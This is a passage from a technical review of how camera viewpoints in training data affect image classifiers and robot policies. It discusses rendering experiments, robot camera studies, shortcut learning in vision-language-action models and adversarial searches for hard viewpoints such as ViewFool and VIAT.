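*Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026) reports a related result for a system that uses renderings of each part as reference pictures. Renderings from two camera heights gave higher accuracy than the same number from one height, and using more than 16 improved accuracy little further. This is indirect evidence about training, because the experiment varied only the reference pictures, not the network's training views.

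### What a network can learn from other objects

In the experiments so far, any view left out of training was left out for every class. Real collections are often uneven, with some objects photographed from all sides and others from only one. The grid experiments by Madan and colleagues, introduced in the first section, cover this case. The training images include every viewpoint, but not every category from every viewpoint.

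One of their datasets contains 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models. The researchers divided a quarter turn around the car into five 18-degree viewpoints, giving 25 car-viewpoint combinations. They withheld one viewpoint for each car and trained on some or all of the remaining combinations.

As the researchers added combinations, the training views also tended to get closer to the withheld ones, which could explain the rise in accuracy. They therefore ran a control that started with the nearest viewpoints and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose, so closeness alone does not explain the benefit of varied views. Luo and Müller's experiment lacks such a control.

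Adding combinations reduces both a viewpoint shortcut and view overfitting, so the grid cannot distinguish their effects. If each viewpoint appears with only two of the five cars, a classifier can narrow the answer to two cars from the viewpoint alone. With four cars per viewpoint, it can rule out only one, but that car is the correct answer when the picture shows a withheld combination.

Madan and colleagues also compared two separate networks, one trained to name the car and the other the viewpoint, with a single network whose layers served both tasks. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but much worse on withheld ones. The separate networks had more neurons that responded strongly to one car from any viewpoint. The researchers scored each such neuron as √(S × I), where S measures how much more it responds to its preferred car than to others and I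 measures how little that response changes with viewpoint. Higher scores correlated with higher accuracy on withheld combinations, but this doesn't prove that the specialised neurons caused the improvement.

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, examined which new views of an object a network can learn to recognise by seeing other objects. They trained it to tell 50 airplanes apart, showing some from every orientation and the rest only within a narrow band of orientations, and did the same with cars and with figures made of blocks. As the number of fully seen objects rose from 10 to 40, with the total held at 200,000 images, the network became better at recognising the others in new orientations, but only when the new view was roughly a familiar image rotated in its own plane. In principle, such a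 network could recognise a familiar side view of an airplane turned upside down, but not the airplane's nose from the front.

To measure how close a turn comes to this, the researchers used

E = max |**c** · **e**|

where **c** is the direction of the camera's line of sight and **e** is the axis of the turn from a familiar orientation to the new one, both of length 1. The maximum is taken over all familiar orientations. E is 1 when the object turns exactly in the plane of the picture, and 0 when it can reach the new orientation only by turning about an axis at right angles to the line of sight. They combined E with the size of the turn and the similarity of the object's outline to predict where the network would succeed.

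In this design, too, orientation carries information about the label. Outside the narrow band, every training picture shows one of the fully seen objects, so a classifier could learn that the other objects never appear there. This shortcut would make the right answer less likely in every new orientation, including rotations in the plane of the picture. Since the network often succeeded on those rotations, the missing views are probably a bigger problem than the shortcut.

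Image-editing software can rotate a photograph in the plane of the picture. When Siddiqui and colleagues rotated images this way during training, their network got better at recognising objects rotated in that plane, but no better at recognising objects tipped towards or away from the camera. Training on those views requires new photographs or renderings.

### Five views of a painting

Experiments that train and test on renderings can't show whether wider views help with real photographs. *SynGallery* (Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with paintings from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The museum's catalogue photographs show each painting from the front under studio lighting, while visitors photograph the paintings at an angle, often through glass and with reflections.

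The researchers placed catalogue images of 4,898 paintings on the walls of virtual galleries. They rendered each painting from five camera positions on a horizontal arc, one straight ahead and the others 30 and 60 degrees to either side, which produced 24,490 renderings. The lighting, walls, frames and glass varied between paintings. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 to give similar numerical descriptions to images of the same painting. To identify the painting in a visitor's photograph, the system found the catalogue images with the most similar descriptions.

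The main test used 148 visitor photographs and 12,403 catalogue pictures. The score, called GAP⁻, ranks the answers by confidence and rewards a system for being right when it is confident:

GAP⁻ = (1/M) × Σ p(i) r(i)

Here M is the number of photographs, r(i) is 1 if the i-th most confident answer is right and 0 otherwise, and p(i) is the share of the i most confident answers that are right. The table gives the score as a percentage, with the number of correct answers calculated from the reported accuracy.

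| Training images | Number of images | GAP⁻ | Correct out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue photographs | 12,403 | 67.18 | 104 |
| Renderings, front view only | 4,898 | 68.55 | 104 |
| Renderings, three views | 14,694 | 74.31 | 112 |
| Renderings, five views | 24,490 | 74.38 | 112 |

Training on all five views instead of catalogue photographs raised the score by 7.2 points, and going back to one view removed 5.8 of those points. Every painting was viewed from the same camera positions, so the viewpoint could not predict which painting was in a picture. The network trained on front views had therefore overfitted to that view rather than learned a viewpoint shortcut.

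The front-view set also had only a fifth as many images, which could explain part of its lower score. The number of images seems to matter less than the views, since training on 12,403 renderings from the full mix of views still gave a score of 73.47. But the researchers did not test 4,898 renderings spread over all five views, which would be the direct comparison. The sample of photographs is also small, so the gain from using five views instead of one is just eight more correct answers.

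Varied scenery contributed little, as the score was already 73.78 with five views and the same gallery scene throughout. Adding compression, noise, lower resolution and motion blur to the training pictures to imitate phone cameras reduced the score by 3.8 points. Bartkowiak and colleagues suggest that this destroyed the fine details that distinguish one painting from another.

A painting is also unusually easy to view from the side because it is flat, and an oblique view mostly distorts the same picture. But a cup or a car shows new parts and hides others as the camera moves around it, so three or five views may not be enough.

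### Small jitter and wide ranges

Designers of rendering software often add viewpoint jitter, small random changes to the camera's position, direction or distance around a set pose. In *SynGallery*, for instance, each camera could turn by up to 5 degrees either way and move slightly along two axes, with new random values for every view.

Jitter can also be limited to where the camera points. In *OnlineSplatter*, Huang, Foo and colleagues (2025) used this kind to train a system that builds 3D models of moving objects from video. For each training object, they moved a virtual camera along a smooth path at changing heights and distances. In every frame, they shifted the point it aimed at by up to 5 centimetres along each axis, so the object was not always exactly centred. This jitter mostly changes the framing, since the different viewpoints come from the path.

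Moving a camera reveals slightly more of an object's sides, while re-aiming it only shifts the object in the picture. If a camera at distance d moves sideways by s and turns back towards the object, the viewing direction changes by arctan(s/d). Luo and Müller placed the camera at a distance of 1 unit and offset it by up to 0.1 units, which changes the direction by at most 5.7 degrees. The fixed-view network therefore trained with slight variation in viewing angle, and still scored only 15.6% on the shared test. Because all four training sets included the offset, we can't tell whether it helped a little.

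A brief search found no experiment that isolates small viewpoint jitter in an ordinary classifier. The closest match is in the *SynGallery* tests, which added one kind of variation after another. Varying the picture frames lowered GAP⁻ from 75.32 to 72.61. Adding jitter, the last step, then raised it to 74.38, an increase from 109 correct answers to 112. The network trained with neither change thus did slightly better than the one trained with both. These two steps changed the result by only three or four photographs, so they are not clear evidence for or against jitter.

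A direct test would be to train one classifier on a fixed pose and others on the same pose with jitter of 5, 10 and 20 degrees, then measure accuracy at increasing angles from that pose. The paperclip results suggest that jitter would widen the range of views the classifier recognizes by roughly the size of the jitter, but would barely improve accuracy on the far side of the object.

Small jitter is also a poor remedy when the viewpoint is a shortcut. Suppose the shop from the first section, which photographs cups from above and bowls from the side, 90 degrees apart, adds uniform random jitter of up to j degrees in either direction. If the two classes are equally common and their poses are d degrees apart, the best guess from the angle alone is right with probability

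1/2 + d/(4j), if d is at most 2j

For smaller jitter, the two ranges don't overlap and the guess is always right. With d = 90, jitter of 5 degrees therefore leaves the shortcut intact, and even at 60 degrees the guess is right 87.5% of the time. The angle helps distinguish cups from bowls, however wide the ranges, unless both classes have the same distribution of views.

Continuous-viewpoint training, which draws views from a range of camera poses, can address both failures if all classes share the range. None of these experiments directly compares it with training on a list of separate poses that covers the same range. The paperclip networks did well between evenly spaced views, and three views of a painting worked as well as five, so a list with moderate gaps may be enough for some objects. With a continuous range, the designer doesn't have to guess how large the gaps can be. A moving camera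 can supply such views of real objects, as in *The Moving Eye* (2026), a robot study covered in the next section.

How the software draws random angles also affects how evenly the pictures cover the possible viewing directions. Luo and Müller drew φ uniformly between 0 and 180 degrees, so half of the full-range pictures came from within 45 degrees of straight above or straight below, although those views make up only 29% of all directions. Drawing cos φ uniformly between −1 and 1 would cover the directions evenly. Even then, the views on which the classifier fails may be rare in the training set, so some researchers search for those views and train on them.

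## Robot cameras: fixed, varied and continuously moving views

The rendering experiments left open whether a continuous range of views trains a network better than a list of separate poses. Robot researchers have compared the two using robot policies, which are networks that take camera pictures, and often a written instruction, and output arm movements instead of a class label. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a script steering the arm through a task.

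The results apply only partly to image classifiers. A robot policy has to work out where an object is as well as what it is, and moving the camera disrupts locating the object more than recognizing it. After a small turn of the camera, a cup still looks like a cup, but the same spot in the picture corresponds to a different place on the table. A policy may therefore fail on views where a classifier would still name the object. But policies and classifiers often use the same image networks, and someone has to decide which views to record for either one.

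### A camera on a second arm

In *The Moving Eye*, one robot arm picks up objects and carries a small camera on its wrist. A second arm holds another camera, which watches the scene from outside. The researchers recorded demonstrations under three conditions:

- **Fixed view:** the outside camera has the same pose in every recording.
- **Multi-fixed view:** the camera stays still during a recording but changes its pose between groups of recordings.
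- **Moving view:** the camera travels along a random path during the recording, within the same region as the multi-fixed poses. It moves at 5 centimetres per second, and its viewing direction turns by about 11 degrees per second on average.

The main policy was Gr00t N1, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes both pictures and written instructions. One task was to put pens into a holder, and the other was to pick up and place five kinds of small object, such as a watch or a roll of tape. For tests with a moving camera, the researchers prepared 40 camera paths in advance and reused them.

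### One fixed view against a moving camera

The first experiment compared a policy trained only on the fixed view with one trained on mixed data.

| Training data | Success with fixed camera | Success with moving camera |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed view | 85.0% | 43.0% |
| Mixed | 86.0% | 83.0% |

The drop from 85% to 43% is better described as view overfitting than as shortcut learning, the paper's term. The camera had the same pose in every recording, so the view gave no information about which movement was right. The policy could have learned to map each position in the image to a position on the table, a rule that is correct only for that camera pose.

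The drop might have been larger without the wrist camera, which worked normally in both tests. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) left out the wrist camera so that their policies could not fall back on it. In their simulation, π0, another VLA, succeeded in 65.3% of attempts from its single training view and in 6.3% after the camera turned 15 degrees.

The table seems more likely to describe the five-object task than the pen task, but *The Moving Eye* doesn't make this clear. It reports exactly the same moving-camera scores, 43.0% and 83.0%, for a later experiment on the five-object task with 2,400 recordings, without stating whether these are the same runs. It also describes fixed-view recordings only for the five objects, and the best mixture for the pen task scored 89.0% on the moving test. However, its description of the first experiment mentions a holder,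 which suggests the pen task.

If so, "mixed" means that half the recordings showed the five objects from one fixed camera, and the other half showed pens from many fixed and moving cameras. The policy would then have learned from the pens to cope with a moving camera, and applied this to objects it had seen only from a fixed camera. This would resemble the transfer between airplanes that Cooper and colleagues found, and would be a more useful result than it appears from the table.

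The gain is too large to be noise. The five-object scores come from 100 tries each, with standard deviations of 16.1 points for the fixed-view policy and 6.0 for the mixed one, and the mixed policy also led by at least 31 points with 600, 1,200 and 1,800 recordings. The cause is less certain because the mixture also contains more data. A pen recording has up to five grasps and about 2.5 times as many frames as a five-object recording, so a half-and-half mixture has about 1.75 times as many frames as the same number of five-object recordings. Adding pen recordings from the fixed camera instead would show how much of the gain comes from the views.

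### Why motion alone trained badly

The researchers then varied the proportions of moving and multi-fixed recordings for the pen task and tested every policy with a moving camera.

| Moving : multi-fixed recordings | Success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 54.8% | 10.7 |
| 1 : 1 | 83.3% | 7.1 |
| 1 : 3 | 89.0% | 5.7 |
| Multi-fixed only | 80.5% | 6.1 |

The moving-only policy did worst, although its training data matched the test most closely. According to the paper, the constantly changing picture makes it hard for training to converge. Still recordings provide stable examples of the task, and moving ones make the policy less dependent on particular camera poses.

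This is plausible, and the paper reports the same difficulty with other kinds of policy, but no experiment tests the explanation. If convergence is the problem, longer training or more moving recordings should narrow the gap. The paper also attributes the benefit of motion to dense, nearly uniform sampling of views, which on its own would favour the moving-only data.

Whether the 1:3 mixture really beats multi-fixed data depends on what the standard deviations measure, which the paper doesn't specify. The researchers ran pen tests in groups of 40 tries and report 400 tries per score. For a policy that succeeds 80.5% of the time, chance alone would make the results of such groups vary by

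√(0.805 × 0.195 / 40) = 6.3 points

The reported spread is 6.1, so it probably measures variation between groups of tries with a single trained policy. If so, the 8.5-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 and is unlikely to be chance, but the 2.8-point advantage of the 1:1 mixture could easily be chance. Neither comparison shows how much the results would change if the policy were trained again. The researchers also used the same test to pick 1:3 as the best ratio.

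The evidence from other policies is weaker. The best mixture beat multi-fixed data by 8.1 points for ACT, 13.8 for Pi0 and 26.8 for Diffusion Policy, with standard deviations of up to 21.8 points. The researchers chose the best of three ratios for each policy after seeing the scores, which would favour the mixtures even if motion had no effect. The best ratio for Pi0 had only one moving recording for every eleven still ones. The gains across all three policies are some evidence of a benefit, but the paper's claim that it is universal is too strong.

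If the first experiment did use the five objects, the paper has no fixed-view score for pens. It would then show that adding some motion to many fixed views improves results, but not how much better many fixed views are than one.

### The shifted pen holder

To test a real shortcut, the researchers also trained a policy on multi-fixed recordings in which they deliberately kept the pen holder in place and varied only the pen. The policy could therefore learn where to release the pen without locating the holder. The researchers then tested it with the holder moved by one diameter.

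| Training data | Holder in its usual place | Holder moved |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-fixed, holder kept in place | 95.0% | 71.9% |
| Mixed 1 : 3, holder position varied | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The first policy lost 23.1 points and the second lost 1.3. These percentages are consistent with 160 tries per score, although the paper lists 400 for pen tasks. The difference between the two policies is large with either number of tries.

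The result can't be attributed to camera motion, because the mixed data also varied the holder's position. Varying the holder's position counters this shortcut directly and might have worked just as well with fixed cameras. Testing a policy trained on multi-fixed recordings with a varied holder would show whether camera motion was needed. The comparison of ratios included such a policy, but the researchers don't report its score on the shifted-holder test.

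### Moving the objects as well

*MOVE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) got good results from moving recordings alone. In simulation, the object slides across the table while the arm reaches for it, the target moves while the arm carries the object there, and the camera moves throughout. Speeds are random, with slow ones more likely. The researchers compared this with static recordings with the same total number of time steps. Each static recording had its own random camera pose, which makes this similar to the multi-fixed condition. Across ten tasks, average success was 39.1% with motion and 22.2% without.

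This seems to contradict the poor result for moving-only data in *The Moving Eye*, but much of the gain may come from moving the objects. In a preliminary test where the arm always grasped the object at one of nine points, the researchers compared objects that started there with objects that slid there. Sliding the objects raised success across the whole table from 29.5% to 80.8%. Adding camera motion to object and target motion improved the pick-and-place policy further, so a moving camera does not always harm training. Slower motion or the scripted demonstrations may explain why training succeeded here.

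Wang and colleagues also measured how success rates change when the training data becomes more varied but not larger. A policy trained on static recordings succeeded in 67.5% of attempts when only the object's position varied, 44.7% when the target's position varied too, and 31.7% when the camera pose also varied. In every case, the test varied the same things as the training data. Adding views therefore requires more recordings, or recordings that contain more than one view.

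The camera did not move in their tests on a real robot, so the results are not evidence about viewpoint. With 35,000 time steps, success rose from one in 30 attempts to seven, and with 75,000 it rose from seven to eleven.

### When the camera gives away the task

Large robot datasets often don't show every task from every view, because they combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, tables and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, which has more than a million recordings. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. A policy can therefore infer the task from the view without using the instruction. In simulation, three policies trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel but tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

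The researchers measure the link between task u and view v with normalised mutual information. For two equally large sub-datasets that have no tasks or views in common, and in which task and view are independent, it is

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here I is the information the view gives about the task, H measures how varied the tasks or views are, and C is the total variety of tasks and views within the two sub-datasets. All three are in bits. With one task and one view in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views in each, C is 8 and the result falls to 1/3.

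The formula overstates how much variety protects against shortcuts. I equals 1 bit in both examples because the view always identifies the sub-dataset a recording belongs to. Adding tasks helps because each view is then compatible with several tasks. Adding views may make the cue less available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, but the cue remains just as predictive.

A second formula in the paper gives an upper limit on the link when the sub-datasets overlap. The limit falls to zero if every task and view occurs in both, but this cannot be right in general. Suppose one sub-dataset uses camera A in 99% of its recordings and task 1 in 99%, and the other uses camera B and task 2 at the same rates. All combinations occur, yet someone who guesses the task from the camera is right 98% of the time. The link therefore also depends on how often each combination occurs.

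Adding camera views can make shortcut learning worse. In simulated tests, Xing and colleagues increased the number of views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, and one policy's success rate on new combinations of task and view fell to zero. Widening the range of views within each sub-dataset, or bringing the two sub-datasets' ranges closer together, reduced shortcut learning in all three policies they tested.

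The researchers also tested the shortcut on a real robot with two cameras. In 20 demonstrations filmed from the left, the arm picked up a tissue bag, and in 20 filmed from the right, it picked up a snack bag. Both bags lay on the table every time, so both appeared in the footage from each camera. The researchers then told the robot to pick up the snack bag when using the left camera and the tissue bag when using the right. People watched the videos and gave each attempt a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the other task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it followed the instruction.

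| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed from both sides | 0 | 75% |
| With generated pictures from the other side | 0.15 | 55% |

Overfitting to camera views cannot easily explain the original failures, because the policy had trained with both cameras and the robot often went for the wrong bag. The third object helped even though it didn't add either of the missing combinations. It gave the policy training examples that paired one camera with more than one instruction. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the result comes from about 20 attempts per policy and the new object also added training data.

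*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) reports that VLAs built on different pretrained vision-language models differ greatly in how readily they learn such shortcuts. Information about the view or background entered early layers in all of them, but some made better use of the instruction in later layers. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) also tests policies on swapped pairings of task and view, and reports that its training method reduces reliance on the shortcut.

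Shortcut cues can also come from non-visual data. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ViewPACT*, found that several policies depended heavily on readings of the robot's own position. Hiding these readings sharply reduced success, but policies retrained on pictures alone recovered much of the loss.

### How far apart the views can be

If a camera can't move during recording, someone has to choose the gaps between its poses. Li and colleagues compared three spacings in simulation. They placed cameras along a half circle around the robot, trained policies on views 15, 30 or 45 degrees apart, and tested them on views in between. One policy was the standard π0. The other was their own version, CamVLA, which predicts a movement relative to the camera, such as "towards the left of the picture", and separately estimates how the camera is turned relative to the robot. It then converts the movement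 with

Δp(robot) = R × Δp(camera)

where Δp is the change in the hand's position and R is the estimated rotation. The last column of the table shows what happened when the researchers supplied the true camera pose.

| Spacing | Training views | π0 | CamVLA | CamVLA, true camera pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 13 | 33.2% | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| 30° | 7 | 25.5% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| 45° | 5 | 16.8% | 21.2% | 26.3% |

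Spacing the views more closely helped every version, but some of the gain may come from having more demonstrations. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations per task from each view and don't mention equalising the totals, so the policies with 15-degree spacing probably had 2.6 times as many demonstrations as those with 45-degree spacing.

Supplying the true pose did not prevent the decline, so errors in estimating the camera's rotation cannot be the main cause. The researchers attribute the decline to how unfamiliar the scene looks from new angles, which is also a problem for classifiers. The smaller amount of data could also have caused the decline.

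At 15-degree spacing, the gaps between training views lowered success only slightly. On average, π0 succeeded in 33.2% of attempts from unseen views and 36.5% from the better of the two neighbouring training views. This agrees with the paperclip experiments, where networks did well between evenly spaced views. Learning so many views may lower success more. The single-view π0 scored 65.3% from its own view, while the version trained on 13 views scored no more than 42.0% from the same direction, although the two results may cover different tasks.

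On a real robot, small camera movements mattered more. The researchers trained on five camera positions, then turned three of the cameras by up to 15 degrees. π0's success rate fell from 63.3% to 16.0%, and CamVLA's fell from 79.0% to 29.3%. CamVLA still did better than π0 after the turn, but much of that advantage existed beforehand, since both lost about the same number of percentage points.

### How the network handles many views

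How much varied cameras lower performance also depends on the design of the policy. Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, trained policies to open a simulated cabinet, using two outside cameras and one on the wrist. They kept the outside cameras fixed in one comparison and placed them at random in the other. Each comparison used the same arrangement in training and testing. The score is how far the robot opened the door, as a percentage of what an expert program achieved.

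The full design keeps separate features for each patch of the picture and labels each patch with its position in space relative to the robot. Each of the other rows describes the same design with one part changed.

| Design | Fixed cameras | Random cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 69.1% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-18 as the image network | 67.2% | 60.9% |
| All patches pooled into one summary | 60.0% | 35.1% |
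| Patches labelled by their place in the picture | 59.1% | 39.5% |

With fixed cameras, the four designs differ by at most 10 points, so a test with one camera arrangement would miss most of the difference between them. With random cameras, pooling the patches or labelling them by their place in the picture lowers performance by 25 to 29 points. The choice of image network matters much less. Even ResNet-18, the network that Luo and Müller used for their four camera ranges, drops only 6.3 points when the cameras vary.

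Pooling discards locations. A robot needs them to reach for a handle, but a classifier can name the cabinet without them, so the pooling result doesn't mean that image classifiers should avoid pooling. The full design requires depth measurements and the exact pose of every camera, which ordinary photographs lack.

Random placement did not solve the problem of views outside the training range either. When Nakura and colleagues added higher and more oblique camera positions than any in training, the full design's score fell from 64.4% to 51.4%. Two other ways of giving a policy information about the cameras scored 45.6% and 29.8%.

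## Searching for the views on which a classifier fails, and training on them

In the rendering and robot experiments, researchers chose the camera poses in advance and measured average success. An average can hide a few angles from which a classifier almost always fails, and random sampling from a wider camera range may rarely include them. With a renderer, a program can search for these angles directly, because the viewpoint is described by a few numbers. The program changes the numbers, renders the image again and checks whether the classifier's loss has risen.

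### Early searches with 3D models

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They kept the shape, texture and plain background fixed and changed only the object's pose, which takes six numbers: three angles and three coordinates. Apart from the lighting, turning an object in front of a fixed camera gives the same views as moving the camera around it. The search looked for the pose

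w* = argmax f_t(R(w))

where w is the list of six numbers, R(w) is the rendered picture and f_t is the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen wrong label t. To find out which way to move, the program nudged each number up and down and compared the losses. Starting from the best of many random poses, this produced the chosen wrong label in a median of 92% of trials, compared with 78% for random search alone.

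The classifier, Inception-v3, named the objects correctly in 83.2% of ordinary views, but on random poses its accuracy for the median object was only 3.09%. Rotation explains only part of this drop, because the random poses also varied in depth over a range of 28 units, while objects in the ordinary views were 4 to 8 units from the camera. Most of the correct answers on random poses came from nearer objects. Still, a small rotation could be enough to cause an error. Starting from correctly classified poses, the smallest tilt that produced a wrong answer was typically about 8 degrees.

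Alcorn and colleagues then added failing poses of the 30 objects to the training data of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The added poses came from one 3D model per class, so the network could learn how one particular bus looks from below without learning how buses in general look from there.

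### Checking the failures against photographs

A classifier may also fail on a rendering because the rendering is unrealistic. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *3DB*, checked for this with software that renders objects in many poses and settings and records where a classifier fails. They built a 3D model of a real studio room and searched for renderings in it that a ResNet-18 misclassified. For each object, they chose five renderings that the network had classified correctly and five that it had not. They then photographed the real object in the same poses, using a phone app to line it up.

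The network was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Because half of the chosen renderings were failures, agreement would have been about 50% if the results on renderings and photographs were unrelated. The results matched less reliably for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill.

Researchers can also test unusual views with photographs instead of rendered images. The ObjectNet dataset (Barbu and colleagues, 2019) contains photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and camera viewpoints. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report that a ResNet-50 scored 35.9% on the ObjectNet categories that overlapped with its training classes, against 85.6% on ImageNet photographs of its 100 classes. Viewpoint alone can't explain this gap, because the backgrounds and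 object rotations changed too. ResNet-50 is also an old network, so its score is a poor guide to how current models do on ObjectNet.

### ViewFool: searching for a region of hard views

The searches above need a finished 3D model of the object. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, learned one from pictures instead, and searched for a whole region of failing views rather than a single pose:

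1. They collected 100 pictures of an object from different sides and trained a neural radiance field (NeRF) on them. A NeRF is a network that gives a colour and a density for any point in space and viewing direction. To draw a pixel, the renderer adds up the colours along the line of sight, giving less weight to points that are nearly transparent or hidden behind others.
2. They described the camera pose by six numbers, called v, which consist of three angles and three shifts. They limited each number to a range meant to keep the object recognisable to people.
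3. They defined a probability distribution over poses, p(v). The program draws six numbers from a Gaussian, or bell curve, with an adjustable centre and width for each number, and squeezes them into the allowed ranges.
4. At each step, the program drew 50 poses, rendered them and recorded the classifier's loss. It then adjusted the centres and widths so that poses with a high loss became more likely. It repeated this for 100 steps.

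The program looks for the distribution that maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λH(p(v))

Here R(v) is the rendered picture, f is the classifier, y is the correct label, L is the loss and E is the average over poses drawn from p(v). H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term.

Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to the single worst pose. That pose would be hard to reproduce with a real camera, and the failure might come from a flaw in the NeRF. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the angle around the object grew from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, while the share of sampled views that a ResNet-50 misclassified fell only from 92.0% to 88.8%. The network misclassified only 54.0% of views from random poses within the same limits.

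Dong and colleagues photographed eight real objects on white paper, ran the search, and then filmed each object from viewpoints near the pose the search had found. The ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, but made no errors on the eighth, an orange. An orange looks much the same from every side, and Alcorn and colleagues also found that their classifier performed far better on ball-like objects.

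The researchers then rendered 100 hard views of each of 100 synthetic objects to make a test set called ImageNet-V, and ran 40 classifiers on it. Most classifiers scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer. All the ImageNet-V images have a white background, so misleading scenery cannot explain the errors.

These scores don't predict accuracy on views chosen at random, because the search selected hard pictures. The search used a ResNet-50, but that choice seems to have little effect on how often other networks fail. Swin-B, a transformer, misclassified 59.6% of the views found with the ResNet-50 and 59.0% of those found with another transformer.

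### Training on the views that the search finds

Ruan and colleagues turned this search into a training method, Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training (VIAT). Its objective is

min over W of Σᵢ max over p(vᵢ) of { E[L(f_W(R(vᵢ)), yᵢ)] + λH(p(vᵢ)) }

f_W is the classifier with parameters W. The sum runs over the training objects. For object i, vᵢ is the camera pose, p(vᵢ) is the distribution of poses and yᵢ is the correct label. L, R, E, H and λ mean the same as in ViewFool. Training alternates between the inner maximisation, which finds views of each object that the current classifier gets wrong, and the outer minimisation, which changes W to reduce the loss on those views.

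A single Gaussian covers one region of hard views, but an object can have several. A network trained on one region may stay weak in the others. Ruan and colleagues therefore used a mixture of Gaussians:

p(u) = Σₖ ωₖ N(u | μₖ, σₖ²)

Here u is the list of six pose numbers before the program maps them into their allowed ranges. Each Gaussian N has its own centre μₖ and width σₖ, and ωₖ is the probability of drawing a pose from that Gaussian. The main experiments used 15 Gaussians per object.

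The researchers also found that objects in the same category tend to be hard to classify from similar angles. For example, the loss on four different sofas followed similar patterns as the camera moved. During training, the program therefore drew an object's views from its own distribution half the time and from that of another object in the category the other half. This helped keep the views varied late in training, when the search tended to settle on a narrow range.

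The search also had to be fast, because it must be repeated as the classifier changes during training. After the first round, the program updated the distribution for only one object per category in each pass through the data. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, an extended version of the work, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report that the new search, which uses a faster kind of NeRF, takes 3 minutes per object instead of ViewFool's 8 hours.

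For the main test, they made 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories, and kept one object per category for validation. They first trained each network on ImageNet photographs, then continued with a mixture of photographs and renderings. The hard views in the table come from the search with several Gaussians.

| Renderings added to the photographs | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, hard views | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, hard views |
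|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Hard views, one Gaussian | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| Hard views, several Gaussians | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Training on hard views instead of random ones raised accuracy by 26.1 points for the ResNet-50 and 15.8 points for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. For the transformer, random views alone had already produced most of the total gain. Using several Gaussians instead of one added only about a point here, but it added 3 to 5 points on views from the original ViewFool search.

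Ordinary accuracy fell by at most a third of a percentage point, much less than the loss from removing the shortcut in the two-cue calculation. One would expect a loss this small if the hard views mainly fill a gap in the training data without removing a useful cue. But the researchers also used 32 photographs for every rendering, which would help preserve both ordinary accuracy and any shortcuts in the photographs.

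The improvement on held-out objects seems to contradict Alcorn and colleagues' result. The most obvious difference is that VIAT used nine training objects per category instead of one. This could explain the conflicting results, since networks in the rendering experiments recognised unfamiliar views better after training on more objects. But the two studies also used different networks, and VIAT searched a narrower range of poses, so the number of objects may not be the whole explanation.

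The gains were much smaller on photographs. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and CO3D, a collection of videos filmed around real objects.

| Training | ObjectNet | CO3D |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 35.92% | 64.68% |
| With random views | 36.02% | 64.90% |
| With VIAT | 37.39% | 66.04% |

These datasets may contain few of the hard views, or what the network learned from renderings may carry over poorly to photographs. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could film new objects from the poses that the search finds, as Dong and colleagues did, and test both networks on the footage.

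The extended paper reports more impressive scores on ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 hard views, where VIAT raised Swin-B's accuracy from 24.00% to 79.25%. But the pictures show the same 1,000 objects that supplied the training and validation sets, so these scores are weak evidence of how well VIAT works on new objects. The set is more informative about models that never trained on these objects. The best of 40 ordinary ImageNet classifiers scored 29.37%, while the largest version of BLIP-2, a vision-language model, scored 57.92%, compared with 83.76% on ordinary renderings of the objects.

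### Views that hide the object's shape

A classifier is not always at fault when it fails on a view. A painting or mirror seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin line. This is an *accidental view*, in which the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape. An upside-down chair is different because people still recognise it, even though the view is rare.

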